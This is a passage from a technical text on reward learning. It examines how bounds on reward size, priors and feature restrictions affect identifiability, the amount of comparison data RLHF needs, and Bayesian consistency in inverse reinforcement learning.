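When choices extend over time, the bound also limits potential shaping. In the earlier two-state example, the person chose evenly between staying and switching in both states, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The formula for compatible rewards gives v(1) − 0.9v(2) − 0.69 for switching from state 1, and v(2) − 0.9v(1) − 0.69 for switching from state 2. These differ by 1.9 × (v(1) − v(2)), and two rewards within the bound can differ by at most 2R. Therefore

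|v(1) − v(2)| ≤ 2R/(1 + γ),

which is 1.05 when R = 1. In the earlier table's second column the difference was 10, so the bound excludes that reward. The most extreme reward left gives 1 for switching from state 1, −1 for switching from state 2, and 0.05 and −0.05 for staying.

As before, the candidates make different predictions when γ falls to 0. The highest predicted probability of leaving state 1 depends on R:

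| R | Largest difference between v(1) and v(2) | Highest probability of leaving state 1 at γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 5.26 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 10.53 | 0.9999 |

A bound of 10 would have left the original problem intact. A bound of 1 limits the size of the error, but the learner still can't tell whether the person would rather leave state 1 or stay. The compatible rewards include both the extreme reward and its mirror image, under which the person leaves only 28% of the time.

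The bound on reward size is more effective when the environment changes only slightly. In an earlier example, a person chose state 1 with probability 73.1%, but shaping with v = (1000, 0) led to the prediction that they would almost never choose it once γ fell from 0.9 to 0.89. With a bound of R = 1, the two entries of v can differ by at most 1.58 in that direction, so the worst prediction is that the person chooses state 1 with probability 72.8%.

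Some of the remaining rewards still rank policies in opposite orders after such a change. For the person who chose evenly at γ = 0.9, state 2 is better at γ = 0.89 if v(1) is above v(2), and state 1 is better if v(1) is below v(2). These two kinds of reward are as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's measure, which ignores scale. But with R = 1 the better state's advantage is at most about 0.01 per step, so following the wrong ranking loses little reward.

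A bound also limits redistribution. The commuter's onward train had an average reward of 9, with a 10% chance of arriving late. If that average is fixed and R = 10, arriving early must be worth between 8.89 and 10, and arriving late between 0 and 10. This rules out the rewards of −991 for early and 9,009 for late, which made a slight improvement in the service look like a large loss. When the chance of lateness falls to 9.9%, the average is between 8.99 and 9.01 under every remaining candidate. The range is narrow because an average of 9 is close to the bound. With R = 100, arriving late could be worth anything from −100 to 100.

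The same kind of check works with any number of states. Compatible rewards are linear in v, so a linear program can determine whether any v keeps all of them within R. If none does, the pair (β, R) is ruled out. The test is usually weaker than in the single choice because a strong preference for one action may reflect later rewards. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the values of two actions can differ by as much as 20, enough to produce odds of hundreds of millions to one at β = 1.

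### Bounds that only fix the units

A limit on reward size is sometimes a claim about the person, which can be false, and sometimes only a choice of units. Under optimal behaviour, R = 1 is a choice of units, because scaling down a person's rewards to fit the bound doesn't change what they do. The same is true of noisy choice with an unknown β, because β can be adjusted to offset any change of scale. Once β is known, scaling down the rewards changes the predicted behaviour, so R = 1 is a claim about the person.

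Another common convention is to require unit length, so that the squares of all the rewards add up to one. Unlike a bound, this excludes the zero reward. For optimal behaviour it keeps exactly one member of each family of positive multiples. But it too becomes a claim if β is fixed. With β = 1 and two options, rewards of unit length differ by at most √2, so nobody could pick the better option more than 80% of the time. (Fixing the length also gives no protection against small errors in the behaviour model, by a theorem that comes up later.)

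In general, a limit on reward size is harmless only if nothing else in the problem has a fixed value in units of reward. A known β, a price and an option with a known reward all violate this condition. The conflict is easy to miss when the limit looks like routine notation. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability*, Lazzati and Metelli restrict all rewards to between 0 and 1. One kind of data they consider is the probability that a person prefers one course of action to another, which they model with the logit formula at β = 1. If each course of action lasts a single step, the total rewards differ by at most 1, so this probability can't exceed 73%. No reward within the limit would fit a person who prefers one of them 90% of the time.

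The limit ε on a demonstrator's shortfall raises the same issue. Kim and colleagues use rewards that add up to one, and note that anyone using another scale must rescale ε to match. With 100 states and 5 actions, the average reward under their convention is 0.002, so an ε of 0.01, which sounds strict, is five times the average reward.

Performance guarantees also depend on the reward's scale. Apprenticeship learning, which infers a reward in order to imitate an expert, often treats the reward as a weighted sum of features. IISc's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, presents a version in which the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and the method finds a policy whose value is within some ε of the expert's. If the absolute values of the expert's weights sum to 5, the same match between features guarantees only that the policy's value is within 5ε.

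Even a bound that only sets the unit of reward needs care when the learner estimates the transition probabilities from data. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares compatible rewards under the true and the estimated probabilities. If the values and margins are held fixed, a reward within [−1, 1] in the true environment can correspond to one outside that range in the estimated environment. The paper's proof shrinks the second reward slightly to bring it back into range. The shrunken reward is still compatible with optimal behaviour, because the compatible set is a cone. With noisy choice and a fixed β, however, it would predict slightly different choices.

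### When the constant matters

In the single-choice case, the bound only limited c, the constant that the person's choices don't determine. c is often not needed. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that analysts can predict choices without knowing the overall level of value.

The level can even depend on a technical convention, the mean assumed for the random shocks in the econometric model. Kang shows that a nonzero mean shifts every action's value by the same amount and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. With a standard Gumbel distribution, whose mean is 0.58, the shift is 5.2 at γ = 0.9.

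The constant matters when the person, or a machine acting for them, can take an outside option with a fixed reward, such as staying at home or ending the task. Suppose this option is worth zero and the person splits 75/25 between A and B. A then runs out, and a machine has to choose between providing B and providing nothing. With R = β = 1, B is worth between −1 and −0.10, so the machine should provide nothing. With R = 2 and the same β, B is worth between −2 and 0.90, so the answer is unclear. The person's choices are the same in both cases, so the answer is clear in the first only because the bound is tighter.

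Observing how often the person chooses the outside option determines c. Suppose the person is offered A, B or nothing and picks them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The split between A and B is still 75/25. Choosing nothing has a reward of 0, so B, which is picked equally often, also has a reward of 0, and A has a reward of log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. The bound of 1 was therefore false, although it was consistent with the choices between A and B alone.

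## How the bound sets the amount of data needed

When people choose noisily, a learner infers the strength of a preference from how often they mistakenly pick the option they like less. People with a strong preference rarely make this mistake, so strong preferences are hard to measure. A reward bound limits how strong a preference can be, and therefore how much data a learner might need. Without a bound, even a long record of choices can give an infinite estimate if it contains no mistakes.

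### What one comparison tells the learner

Take two options with β = 1, so that the person picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation says about an unknown number, is p(1 − p) for a single choice. After n choices the standard error of the estimated Δ is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes

100 / (p(1 − p)) = 100 × (exp(Δ) + 2 + exp(−Δ)) choices.

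| Δ | How often the person picks the worse option | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 27% | 510 |
| 2 | 12% | 950 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 2.2 million |

When Δ is large, the learner in effect estimates it by counting mistakes. A count of 100 mistakes has a sampling error of about 10%, which shifts the estimate of Δ by 0.1. At Δ = 10, the person makes one mistake in 22,000 choices, so observing 100 mistakes takes 2.2 million choices. Each further unit of Δ multiplies the number of choices needed by about 2.7.

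A learner that only has to predict choices between A and B doesn't need a precise estimate of Δ. If it believes Δ is 5 when the true value is 10, its predicted probabilities are off by less than one percentage point. But the size of Δ matters when there is a trade-off. Suppose a machine can give the person either a 10% chance of A, with B otherwise, or a third option that is certain to be 0.7 better than B. The gamble is worth 1 more than B if Δ is 10 but only 0.5 more if Δ is 5, so the right decision depends on the size of Δ, which is hard to infer from choices between A and B.

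### The exponential factor in guarantees

These sample sizes matter for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, a learner fits a reward function to the comparisons, and further training pushes the model towards answers with high reward. Most theory assumes the logit formula with β = 1, called the Bradley–Terry model in this field, so a limit on reward size is also an assumption about how consistently a person chooses the answer with higher reward.

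An early theoretical account comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Their reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The feature vectors have length at most L, and the weights θ have length at most B and add up to zero, restrictions they impose to make θ identifiable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate from n comparisons then has an error of at most

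C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

counting errors only in the directions that the comparisons covered. The constant C doesn't depend on n, but it does depend on the bound. Two options can differ in reward by as much as 2LB, where one comparison carries information of only 1/(exp(2LB) + 2 + exp(−2LB)). With LB = 1 that is 0.105, and with LB = 5 it is 0.000045. A guarantee for every θ within the bound has to cover this worst case, so it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the bound.

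Later papers usually write R_max for the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, which is 2R in the notation used so far. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the factor exp(R_max) to one step in the usual proofs. Comparisons limit the error in the predicted win rate, and the proof converts this into an error in reward by dividing by p(1 − p). An error of 0.1 percentage points in the win rate means an error of 0.004 in Δ when Δ is 0, and 0.15 when Δ is 5. When Δ is 10, the chance of a mistake is itself smaller than 0.1 percentage points, so the learner can't put any upper limit on Δ.

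The problem is worst when the learner chooses its comparisons badly. Several earlier methods compare a new answer from the current model with one from the starting model. As training goes on, the new answers win almost every time, whether they are good or excellent. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a test with a language model. After two rounds of training, a model trained on comparisons between its own answers beat the starting model 86.95% of the time, and one trained on comparisons with the starting model's answers beat it 86.83% of the time. Their average rewards differed much more, at −3.35 and −4.09 respectively.

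Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that the exponential delay can actually occur and is not just an artifact of a loose proof. In one of their examples, three answers have rewards of 0, R_max and R_max − 2, and the starting model nearly always gives the worst one. Both better answers beat the worst one almost every time, so comparing them with it reveals little about which of the two is better. With R_max = 10 and a sufficiently poor starting model, the learner can stay short of the best policy for about 11,000 rounds. However, the guaranteed shortfall is small, at least 0.01 with probability at least 1/64.

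The other example is more troubling for anyone choosing a bound. The three answers have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, so no true difference exceeds 1. The learner draws both answers from its current model. It is optimistic, meaning that among the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well, it favours those that allow a large lead over a fixed baseline. Suppose the baseline is the best answer and the first pair doesn't include it, which has a probability of 4/9. The most optimistic assumption is then that the baseline is worth 0 and the other two answers are worth R_max.

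RLHF also penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, with some weight w. Under the optimistic assumption, the learner gives the best answer with probability at most exp(−R_max/w), so it rarely gets the chance to correct itself. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, it falls short by at least 0.5 in every round from the second up to exp(R_max/w)/2. With w = 0.1, that limit is about 11,000 rounds for an assumed range of 1 and about 240 million for an assumed range of 2, even though the person's rewards are the same. Choosing a loose bound out of caution can therefore greatly increase the amount of data needed.

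### Measuring a large difference in small steps

Suppose nine options lie between A and B in value, dividing the difference into ten gaps of 1. The learner can measure each gap separately and add them up. For the total to have a standard error of 0.1, each gap needs a standard error of 0.032, which takes about 5,100 choices. Measuring all ten gaps takes about 51,000 choices, compared with 2.2 million for comparing A and B directly. Using four gaps of 2.5 instead would take about 23,000.

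With steps of a fixed size, the number of choices needed grows with the square of Δ, because a longer chain has more gaps and each gap needs a more precise estimate. At Δ = 20, a chain with steps of size 1 takes about 200,000 choices, while direct comparison takes about 49 billion.

If no intermediate options exist, a lottery can replace them. A lottery that gives A 10% of the time and B otherwise is worth 1 more than B when Δ is 10. Measuring that advantage to within 0.01 gives Δ to within 0.1, and again takes about 51,000 choices. This works only if the person weighs outcomes by their probabilities, as the reward model assumes.

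Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, also works upwards in steps, called intervals. In each interval, a fixed model, the sampler, supplies one answer in every comparison and the current model supplies the other. After each comparison the learner refits the reward, adding a bonus for reward functions under which the best policy would often beat the sampler. Earlier methods based the bonus on predicted reward, which is hard to infer from comparisons when the gaps in reward are large. At the end of the interval, a random mixture of the models trained so far becomes the next sampler.

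Chen and colleagues' central lemma applies to an answer that is at most 1 better than the sampler's. That answer's shortfall from the best answer is at most 20 × R_max times the difference between the two answers' win rates against the sampler. This bound grows linearly with R_max, not exponentially. The lemma needs a good enough sampler. They prove that each interval brings the sampler about one unit closer to the best answer until the gap is 1 or less, so about R_max intervals are enough.

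The steps work even when the sampler starts far behind. If the best answer is 10 better than the sampler's, it wins 99.995% of the time. Any answer whose win rate is within one percentage point of that is at least 4.6 better than the sampler's. Using such an answer as the new sampler leaves a gap of at most 5.4, and two more rounds with the same tolerance reduce it to at most 1.2 and then 0.06. Comparing only against the original sampler would make it hard to tell the best answer from one that is 0.5 worse, because their win rates would be 99.995% and 99.993%.

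For a final shortfall of at most ε, the number of comparisons SE-POPO needs is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

d · R_max⁷ · log(N/δ) / ε²,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. To see where the seventh power comes from, let T be the number of comparisons in an interval. Each interval adds a probability of order R_max·√(d/T) that the sampler fails to keep up. Over R_max intervals this adds up to R_max²·√(d/T), and a failure can cost as much as R_max. Keeping the resulting shortfall below ε takes a T of order d·R_max⁶/ε², and there are R_max intervals.

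The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the N candidates and that win probabilities are linear in d known features, though an appendix relaxes the linearity. It also requires a starting model that isn't too far from the ideal one and a penalty weight that shrinks as T grows. The user still has to supply R_max, because it sets the number of intervals. If the value is too low, the climb may stop early. If it is twice as high as necessary, the guaranteed amount of data rises by a factor of 128. That factor doesn't depend on R_max, but it would grow with R_max under an exponential guarantee.

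Growth with the seventh power of the range is still steep. Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is larger than exp(R_max) for ranges between about 1.2 and 21. At a range of 21, the better of two answers could lose as rarely as once in a billion comparisons. The theorem shows that exponential growth is avoidable, but it doesn't establish that less data is needed at the ranges a designer is likely to assume.

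The chain of small comparisons only partly matches SE-POPO. Both replace one lopsided comparison with a series of more even ones, and in both the number of steps grows with the range. But the chain takes the intermediate options as given, while SE-POPO has to find them. More importantly, only the chain measures Δ. SE-POPO's guarantee covers the quality of the final policy, and a learner can find the best answer without knowing how much better it is than its starting answer. Someone who needs Δ for a trade-off would still have to measure the steps.

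Chen and colleagues also tested a simplified version on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model in place of human judges. On new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, its win rate after three rounds was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier method with a reward-based bonus and 72.4% for one with no bonus. The simplified version drew both answers from the latest model, left out half of the bonus to save computing time, and ran for three rounds whatever the value of R_max. The small gains are therefore weak evidence about the theorem, especially since the experiments didn't vary the range of rewards.

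### Where later guarantees put the factor

Li and Yan also obtain a guarantee without exponential growth. Their method compares an answer from the current model with one from the previous round's model, and measures optimism relative to the current model instead of a fixed baseline. With A possible answers and no penalty, the average shortfall drops below ε after on the order of (A³R_max³ + A⁴R_max²)/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The powers of R_max are much lower than seven, but the result covers only a fixed list of answers to a single prompt.

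Other papers avoid the factor by assuming a small range. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume rewards between 0 and 1 when they use the Bradley–Terry model, so every comparison carries at least 79% of the maximum information. This helps explain how their method can compare every new answer with one from the starting model, an approach that Li and Yan show is slow when the range is large. The main theorem in *Greedy Sampling*, which also covers preferences that don't come from a reward function, has a different exponential factor, exp(1/w), where w is the penalty weight. Li and Yan report that the best penalty weights for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, were about 0.01 to 0.02. At w = 0.02, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹.

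*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) limits the reward of each step to between 0 and 1, but people compare whole sequences of steps. The paper keeps separate constants for how hard it is to estimate rewards from preferences. The total rewards of two sequences of H steps can differ by as much as H, so under the logit formula such a constant can grow like exp(H).

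A similar issue arises with demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies soft-optimal experts and a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with a bound on the length of the weight vector. Once the number of demonstrations, n, is large enough, the squared error in the weights and the error in predicted behaviour both fall in proportion to 1/n. However, the theorem multiplies the squared error in each direction by the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move in that direction. For one choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p). The theorem therefore limits p(1 − p) times the squared error in Δ, and dividing by p(1 − p) to limit the squared error itself brings back the exponential factor. The minimum number of demonstrations also rises as the curvature falls. A second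 version of the theorem has no such minimum but adds a factor proportional to the bound on the weight vector's length.

Some errors don't shrink with more comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a learner that can't see the true state and infers it with an imperfect model. They also restrict the reward estimate in advance. One part of their upper bound on the estimate's error disappears as comparisons accumulate, but the parts that come from the imperfect model and from a correction that keeps the estimate stable remain.

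### When every choice is the same

At Δ = 5, the person picks A with probability 0.9933, so a run of 100 choices has a 51% chance of containing no mistakes. The likelihood of such a run is p¹⁰⁰, where p is the probability of picking A. This rises towards 1 as Δ increases, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of Δ is infinite. At Δ = 10, even a run of 15,000 choices has about a 50% chance of containing no mistakes.

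Bounding Δ at 2R makes the estimate finite, but after a unanimous run the estimate is exactly 2R, whether the run had one choice or a hundred. This can mislead a learner that picks the option with the highest estimated reward, because an option that has won its only comparison may rank first. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that in some problems this rule has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 however many comparisons the learner collects. To fix this, they lower the estimated rewards of options that appear rarely in the data.

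Unanimous choices set a lower limit on Δ. After 100 of them, the learner can be 95% confident that Δ is at least 3.5, and after 1,000, at least 5.8. But they provide almost no information about how large Δ could be. The probability of 100 unanimous choices is 99.5% if Δ is 10 and practically 100% if Δ is 100, so the learner can't use them to distinguish these values.

For large Δ the likelihood is nearly 1, so a Bayesian learner's posterior has the same tail as its prior, apart from rescaling. After 100 unanimous choices, different priors for Δ give these results:

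| Prior for Δ | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 7.4 |
| Uniform from −100 to 100 | 53 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 5.7 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 11.4 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 100 | 83 |
| Cauchy, centred on 0, scale 1 | infinite |
| Flat over all real numbers | none |

The flat prior is Ramachandran and Amir's "improper" one. After a unanimous run, its posterior has infinite total weight, so it can't be rescaled into probabilities. The Cauchy distribution resembles the normal but has much heavier tails, which fall off as 1/Δ². Its posterior is therefore proper, with a median of 9.9, but has no finite mean. A program that averages random draws from this posterior will still return a number, but that number will keep jumping as draws are added.

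With a normal prior the mean is always finite, but the prior's width largely determines it. For a standard deviation of 10, increasing the number of unanimous choices from 100 to 1,000 would raise the mean from 11.4 to 13.1, while keeping 100 choices and making the prior ten times as wide would raise it to 83. The designer's guess about the scale of human preferences therefore affects the mean more than another 900 observations would.

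If the person mistakenly picks B even once, the likelihood gains a factor of about exp(−Δ) for large Δ, which shrinks faster than the tail of any of these priors. After 99 choices of A and one of B, even the flat prior gives a proper posterior, with a mean of 5.2, and the Cauchy prior gives a finite mean. If Δ is finite, the person will eventually make such a mistake, but this doesn't change the prior's tail for options they have never been offered.

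### Unbounded rewards and complexity-based priors

Some theories of learning use a prior that favours simple hypotheses, weighting each one by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight might halve with every extra bit. Such a prior can include every hypothesis a computer could express, but it has a very heavy tail, because short programs can describe enormous numbers. If the weights fall as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on while the rewards rise as 3, 9, 27 and so on, the products of weight and reward are 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and upwards, and their sum is infinite.

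In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc considers an agent facing an unknown function from actions to outcomes, both represented by whole numbers. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that agrees with the finite set of results it has seen. These probabilities may fall quickly, but not faster than every positive computable function. De Blanc proves that if the size of the utility grows at least as fast as some unbounded computable function, the expected utility of any untried action is undefined.

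The largest number a program of a given length can print grows faster than any computable function of that length. So however quickly the prior's lower limit falls, some programs describe outcomes whose utility outweighs their improbability. The terms of the expected utility sum therefore don't shrink towards zero, and it doesn't converge. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since infinitely many functions agree with any finite record but differ on the next action. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the argument to agents that interact with their environment repeatedly.

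One reply is to bound the utility function, since De Blanc showed that a computable utility function has well-defined expectations under such priors exactly when it is bounded. But a finite bound may still be too large to be much use. Under a bound of 10¹⁰⁰, a hypothesis with a prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ can still contribute about 10⁸⁵ to the expected reward, enough to outweigh every ordinary consideration. A bound low enough to prevent this may conflict with the person's choices.

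The alternative is to keep rewards unbounded and give the prior a thinner tail. Dividing each hypothesis's weight by one plus the size of the reward it implies is enough, because no hypothesis can then contribute more to the expected reward than its original weight. The new weights have no computable lower bound that depends only on program length, so de Blanc's theorem no longer applies. Many practical learners avoid the problem more simply, by using a fixed set of features and a normal prior on the feature weights. The objection to thinning the tail by reward size is that the learner then doubts a hypothesis because it implies large rewards, rather than because it is complicated or fits the evidence badly. If two hypotheses are equally simple but one implies rewards a million times larger, that one starts with about a millionth of the other's weight and needs evidence favouring it by about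 a million to one to catch up.

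## Learning when the prior includes the true reward

Even if the prior makes the true reward a million times less probable than the alternatives, enough observations can make it the most probable, as long as the person's behaviour distinguishes it from them. A posterior is consistent if, as observations accumulate, nearly all of its probability ends up in any neighbourhood of the true parameter, however small. In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz proved a theorem that gives conditions for consistency, and recent results on reward learning build on it.

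### Schwartz's conditions

*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) uses a version that requires a compact parameter space, an identifiable model, and a prior that gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the true parameter.

A candidate's KL divergence is how much higher the log-likelihood of an observation is, on average, under the true distribution than under the candidate. If a person picks A 90% of the time and a candidate predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. A KL neighbourhood contains every candidate whose divergence is below some small number. With β = 1 and a true Δ of 2.2, candidates from about 2.05 to 2.35 have divergences of roughly 0.001 or less. A standard normal prior gives no probability to the exact value 2.2, but it meets the condition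 because it gives 1% to that interval and a positive probability to every narrower interval around 2.2.

A prior can include the true reward in its support and still fail the KL condition, which requires positive prior probability on every KL neighbourhood of the truth. Suppose the learner assumes optimal behaviour and has a normal prior over Δ, the difference in reward between A and B. The person is indifferent, so the true Δ is 0, and sometimes picks each option. Under any other Δ, however close to zero, an optimal person would never pick one of the options, so the KL divergence from the truth is infinite. Every KL neighbourhood therefore contains only Δ = 0, a single point to which the normal prior gives zero probability. Once the person has picked both options, the learner has ruled out all nonzero values of Δ, which together held all the prior probability.

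When there are finitely many unknown rewards, bounding each between −R and R makes the set of candidates compact, as the theorem requires. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) quotes a more general version of the theorem that shows why compactness helps. Instead of compactness and identifiability, this version requires statistical tests that can separate the true reward from all the candidates outside its neighbourhood at once, with error rates that fall to zero as data accumulate. Such tests exist if the set of candidates is compact, the model is identifiable and behaviour varies continuously with the reward.

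For a single noisy choice, the tests exist even without a reward bound. If Δ is 2.2, every candidate value above 3.2 predicts A at least 96% of the time and every candidate value below 1.2 predicts it at most 77% of the time, so counting choices of A eventually rules out both groups.

But a bound is not enough when there are infinitely many unknown rewards. Suppose a person faces situations numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., where situation k comes up with probability 1/2ᵏ, and is indifferent in all of them. Under rival reward function k, the person prefers option A by 1 in situation k and is indifferent everywhere else. All these rivals satisfy a bound of R = 1. After a thousand observations, most situations beyond the tenth have never come up, so infinitely many rivals remain untested, and no test can rule them all out at once.

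### A single reward or a class of rewards

Chan and colleagues study inverse optimisation, where an analyst infers the objective of someone who repeatedly solves an optimisation problem. For example, if a driver pays a £2 toll to save ten minutes but refuses to pay £4, she values a minute at between 20p and 40p. Watching her face the same two tolls a thousand more times adds no information, and within that range the posterior keeps the shape of the prior. If the toll varies enough, the range narrows towards the true value.

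Chan and colleagues prove a general version of this. The posterior settles on the true θ if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, provided that some continuity conditions and two other requirements hold. For every wrong θ, there must be a positive probability of meeting circumstances in which its best decision differs from that of the true θ. Different best decisions must also lead to different distributions of recorded decisions. The theorem allows for errors in the recorded decisions and for a θ that fluctuates from one decision to the next.

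Chan and colleagues make the set of possible θ compact by requiring θ to have unit length, which in their setting only fixes the units. In their numerical tests, the regions meant to contain the true parameter with a stated probability did so about that often, and they shrank as decisions accumulated.

Mandyam and colleagues prove consistency for a method that also uses demonstrations from earlier tasks with known rewards. The method estimates how likely a new demonstration is under a candidate reward by comparing it with earlier demonstrations made under similar rewards. The theorem assumes a compact set of rewards and a prior that gives every KL neighbourhood positive probability. As both sets of demonstrations grow, the posterior settles on the rewards that produce the true behaviour.

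Rewards that produce the same behaviour form an equivalence class, and the theorem does not distinguish between rewards in the same class. The proof applies Schwartz's theorem to these classes. Different classes produce different behaviour by definition, so the model is identifiable. How the posterior divides its probability within the class containing the true reward depends on the prior.

The theorem also requires the earlier tasks to cover the space of rewards well, but the experiments used only two to four earlier reward functions. On a 25-square grid with a reward in one corner, the average inferred reward was highest in the correct corner but wrong in some other squares. Mandyam and colleagues count this as equivalent to the true reward because an agent would still head for that corner. The theorem is stricter and requires the same behaviour everywhere.

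Neither theorem gives a rate at which the posterior converges. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (Goyal and Póczos, 2026) gives one for a more general problem, learning an unknown distribution from n samples. The average error can fall as fast as √(k log n / n), where k is smaller for more concentrated priors. This result assumes that the learner knows the exact prior that generated the true distribution, and that no observation is infinitely more likely under one candidate than under another. When choices are noisy, a reward bound ensures the second condition. For example, with two options and R = β = 1, no choice can be more than 7.4 times as likely under one candidate as under another.

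### The cost of a low prior weight

Each observation adds, on average, the rival's KL divergence to the log of the odds in favour of the true reward. If the true reward starts with a weight of w relative to its rival, the two draw level after about

log(1/w) / KL divergence

observations. With a weight of one in a million and a divergence of 0.05, that is 13.8/0.05, or about 276. A divergence of 0.05 is roughly the difference between a true probability of 90% and a prediction of 78%. The table gives the number of choices needed for other cases in which the person picks A 90% of the time.

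| Starting weight of the true reward | Rival predicts 50% | Rival predicts 78% | Rival predicts 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 12 | 92 | 1,100 |
| One in a million | 37 | 276 | 3,200 |
| One in a billion | 56 | 414 | 4,800 |

Lowering the true reward's prior weight from one in a million to one in a billion increases the evidence needed to identify it by only half, because the amount needed depends on the logarithm of the weight. The similarity of the rival reward affects that amount much more. A designer who is unsure about an unusual reward can therefore give it a very small weight without needing much more evidence, as long as the reward leads to distinctive behaviour.

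These figures are averages. After 276 choices in the middle column, the log odds have a standard deviation of about 4.6, so it would not be unusual for the true reward to be a hundred to one ahead or behind. It takes about 530 choices for the true reward to be ahead in 97.5% of records.

If a rival predicts exactly the same behaviour, the divergence is zero and the odds never change.

### Where the prior never washes out

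Suppose the rewards of A and B have independent standard normal priors. Choices between A and B depend only on the difference between their rewards, so infinitely many choices would reveal that difference exactly. But the sum and difference of two independent normal variables with equal variances are independent, so learning the difference reveals nothing about the average, whose variance stays at 1/2.

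As before, the average matters if A runs out and a machine has to choose between B and nothing, which is worth 0. Given that A is worth 2.2 more than B, the learner's probability that B is worth more than nothing is 6% if both priors are centred on 0, and 44% if both are centred on 1.

The posterior for the average can move even when the data contain no direct information about it. Suppose B's prior has a variance of 4 and A's still has a variance of 1. After learning that the difference is 2.2, the learner expects A to be worth 0.44 and B −1.76, so its estimate of the average falls from 0 to −0.66. It attributes most of the difference to B because its prior was less certain about B. Someone who saw only the estimates before and after might think the choices had revealed how much the person likes the two options overall.

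When choices extend over several steps, the prior has the same lasting influence over potential shaping.

### Restricting the rewards to a known set

A designer who knows something about the form of the reward can exclude other forms. A common restriction is to make the reward a weighted sum of known features, with bounds on the weights. The bounds make the set of allowed rewards compact, and the features remove the ambiguity caused by shaping if no combination of them equals v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for a nonzero v. In the two-state example, suppose the designer knows that the person gets a reward of w for any action that leads to state 1 and nothing otherwise. If the person chooses that action 73% of the time and β = 1, w must be 1.

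Mandyam and colleagues used features to reduce the 100 unknown rewards of a 10 × 10 grid to two weights, one for each coordinate. Their method recovered the signs and relative sizes of the weights. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 measurements and the treatment into three features. They built the simulated doctor's true reward from those three features, so the experiment did not test what happens when the features leave out something the doctor cares about.

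Skalse and Abate analyse the general effect of excluding some rewards from the set of all possible rewards. If behaviour was enough to answer a question about the reward, such as which policy is best, it is still enough after the exclusion. Excluding rewards also can't increase the greatest distance between two rewards that produce the same behaviour. Contrary to their claim, however, it can increase the ambiguity left by the least ambiguous behaviour. If one behaviour fits a single reward and all others fit several, excluding that reward removes the least ambiguous behaviour, so the minimum ambiguity rises.

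Impossibility results carry over to smaller sets of rewards less reliably, because the restriction may exclude the rewards that cause the failure. Earlier results showed that, whatever the true reward is, some compatible rewards fail badly when the environment changes. Knowing that the true reward belongs to a smaller set, such as the set of simple rewards, therefore helps only if the learner must also return a reward from that set.

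One of Skalse and Abate's examples is the set of rewards that don't depend on the next state. No two rewards in this set differ only by redistribution, so the proof that any change in the transition rule can be disastrous no longer applies. Shaping is still a problem, but only in combination with redistribution. Shaping subtracts γv(s′), which takes the reward outside the set unless v is constant. Redistribution can then replace γv(s′) with its average, which brings the reward back into the set.

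Their other example is the set of reward functions that are zero on every transition except one. No two of these differ only by shaping, so the corresponding proof for changes in γ fails too. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, shaping with any non-zero v changes the reward on at least three of the four transitions, but two reward functions from this set can differ on at most two.

If two entries can be non-zero, the ambiguity returns. A reward of 1 for each action that leads to state 1 produces the same behaviour as a reward of 0.53 for staying in state 1, −0.53 for staying in state 2 and 0 for switching. But if γ falls to 0, a person in state 1 stays there 73% of the time under the first reward and 63% under the second. Assuming that the reward is sparse therefore removes the ambiguity only if it is sparse enough compared with the changes that shaping makes.

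A restriction can be useful even when it is only probably true. Skalse and Abate show that if 95% of people have rewards in the set, and the learner returns a reward from the set whenever one fits, then a guarantee for the set holds with at least 95% probability.

### Rewards that change rarely or share a few features

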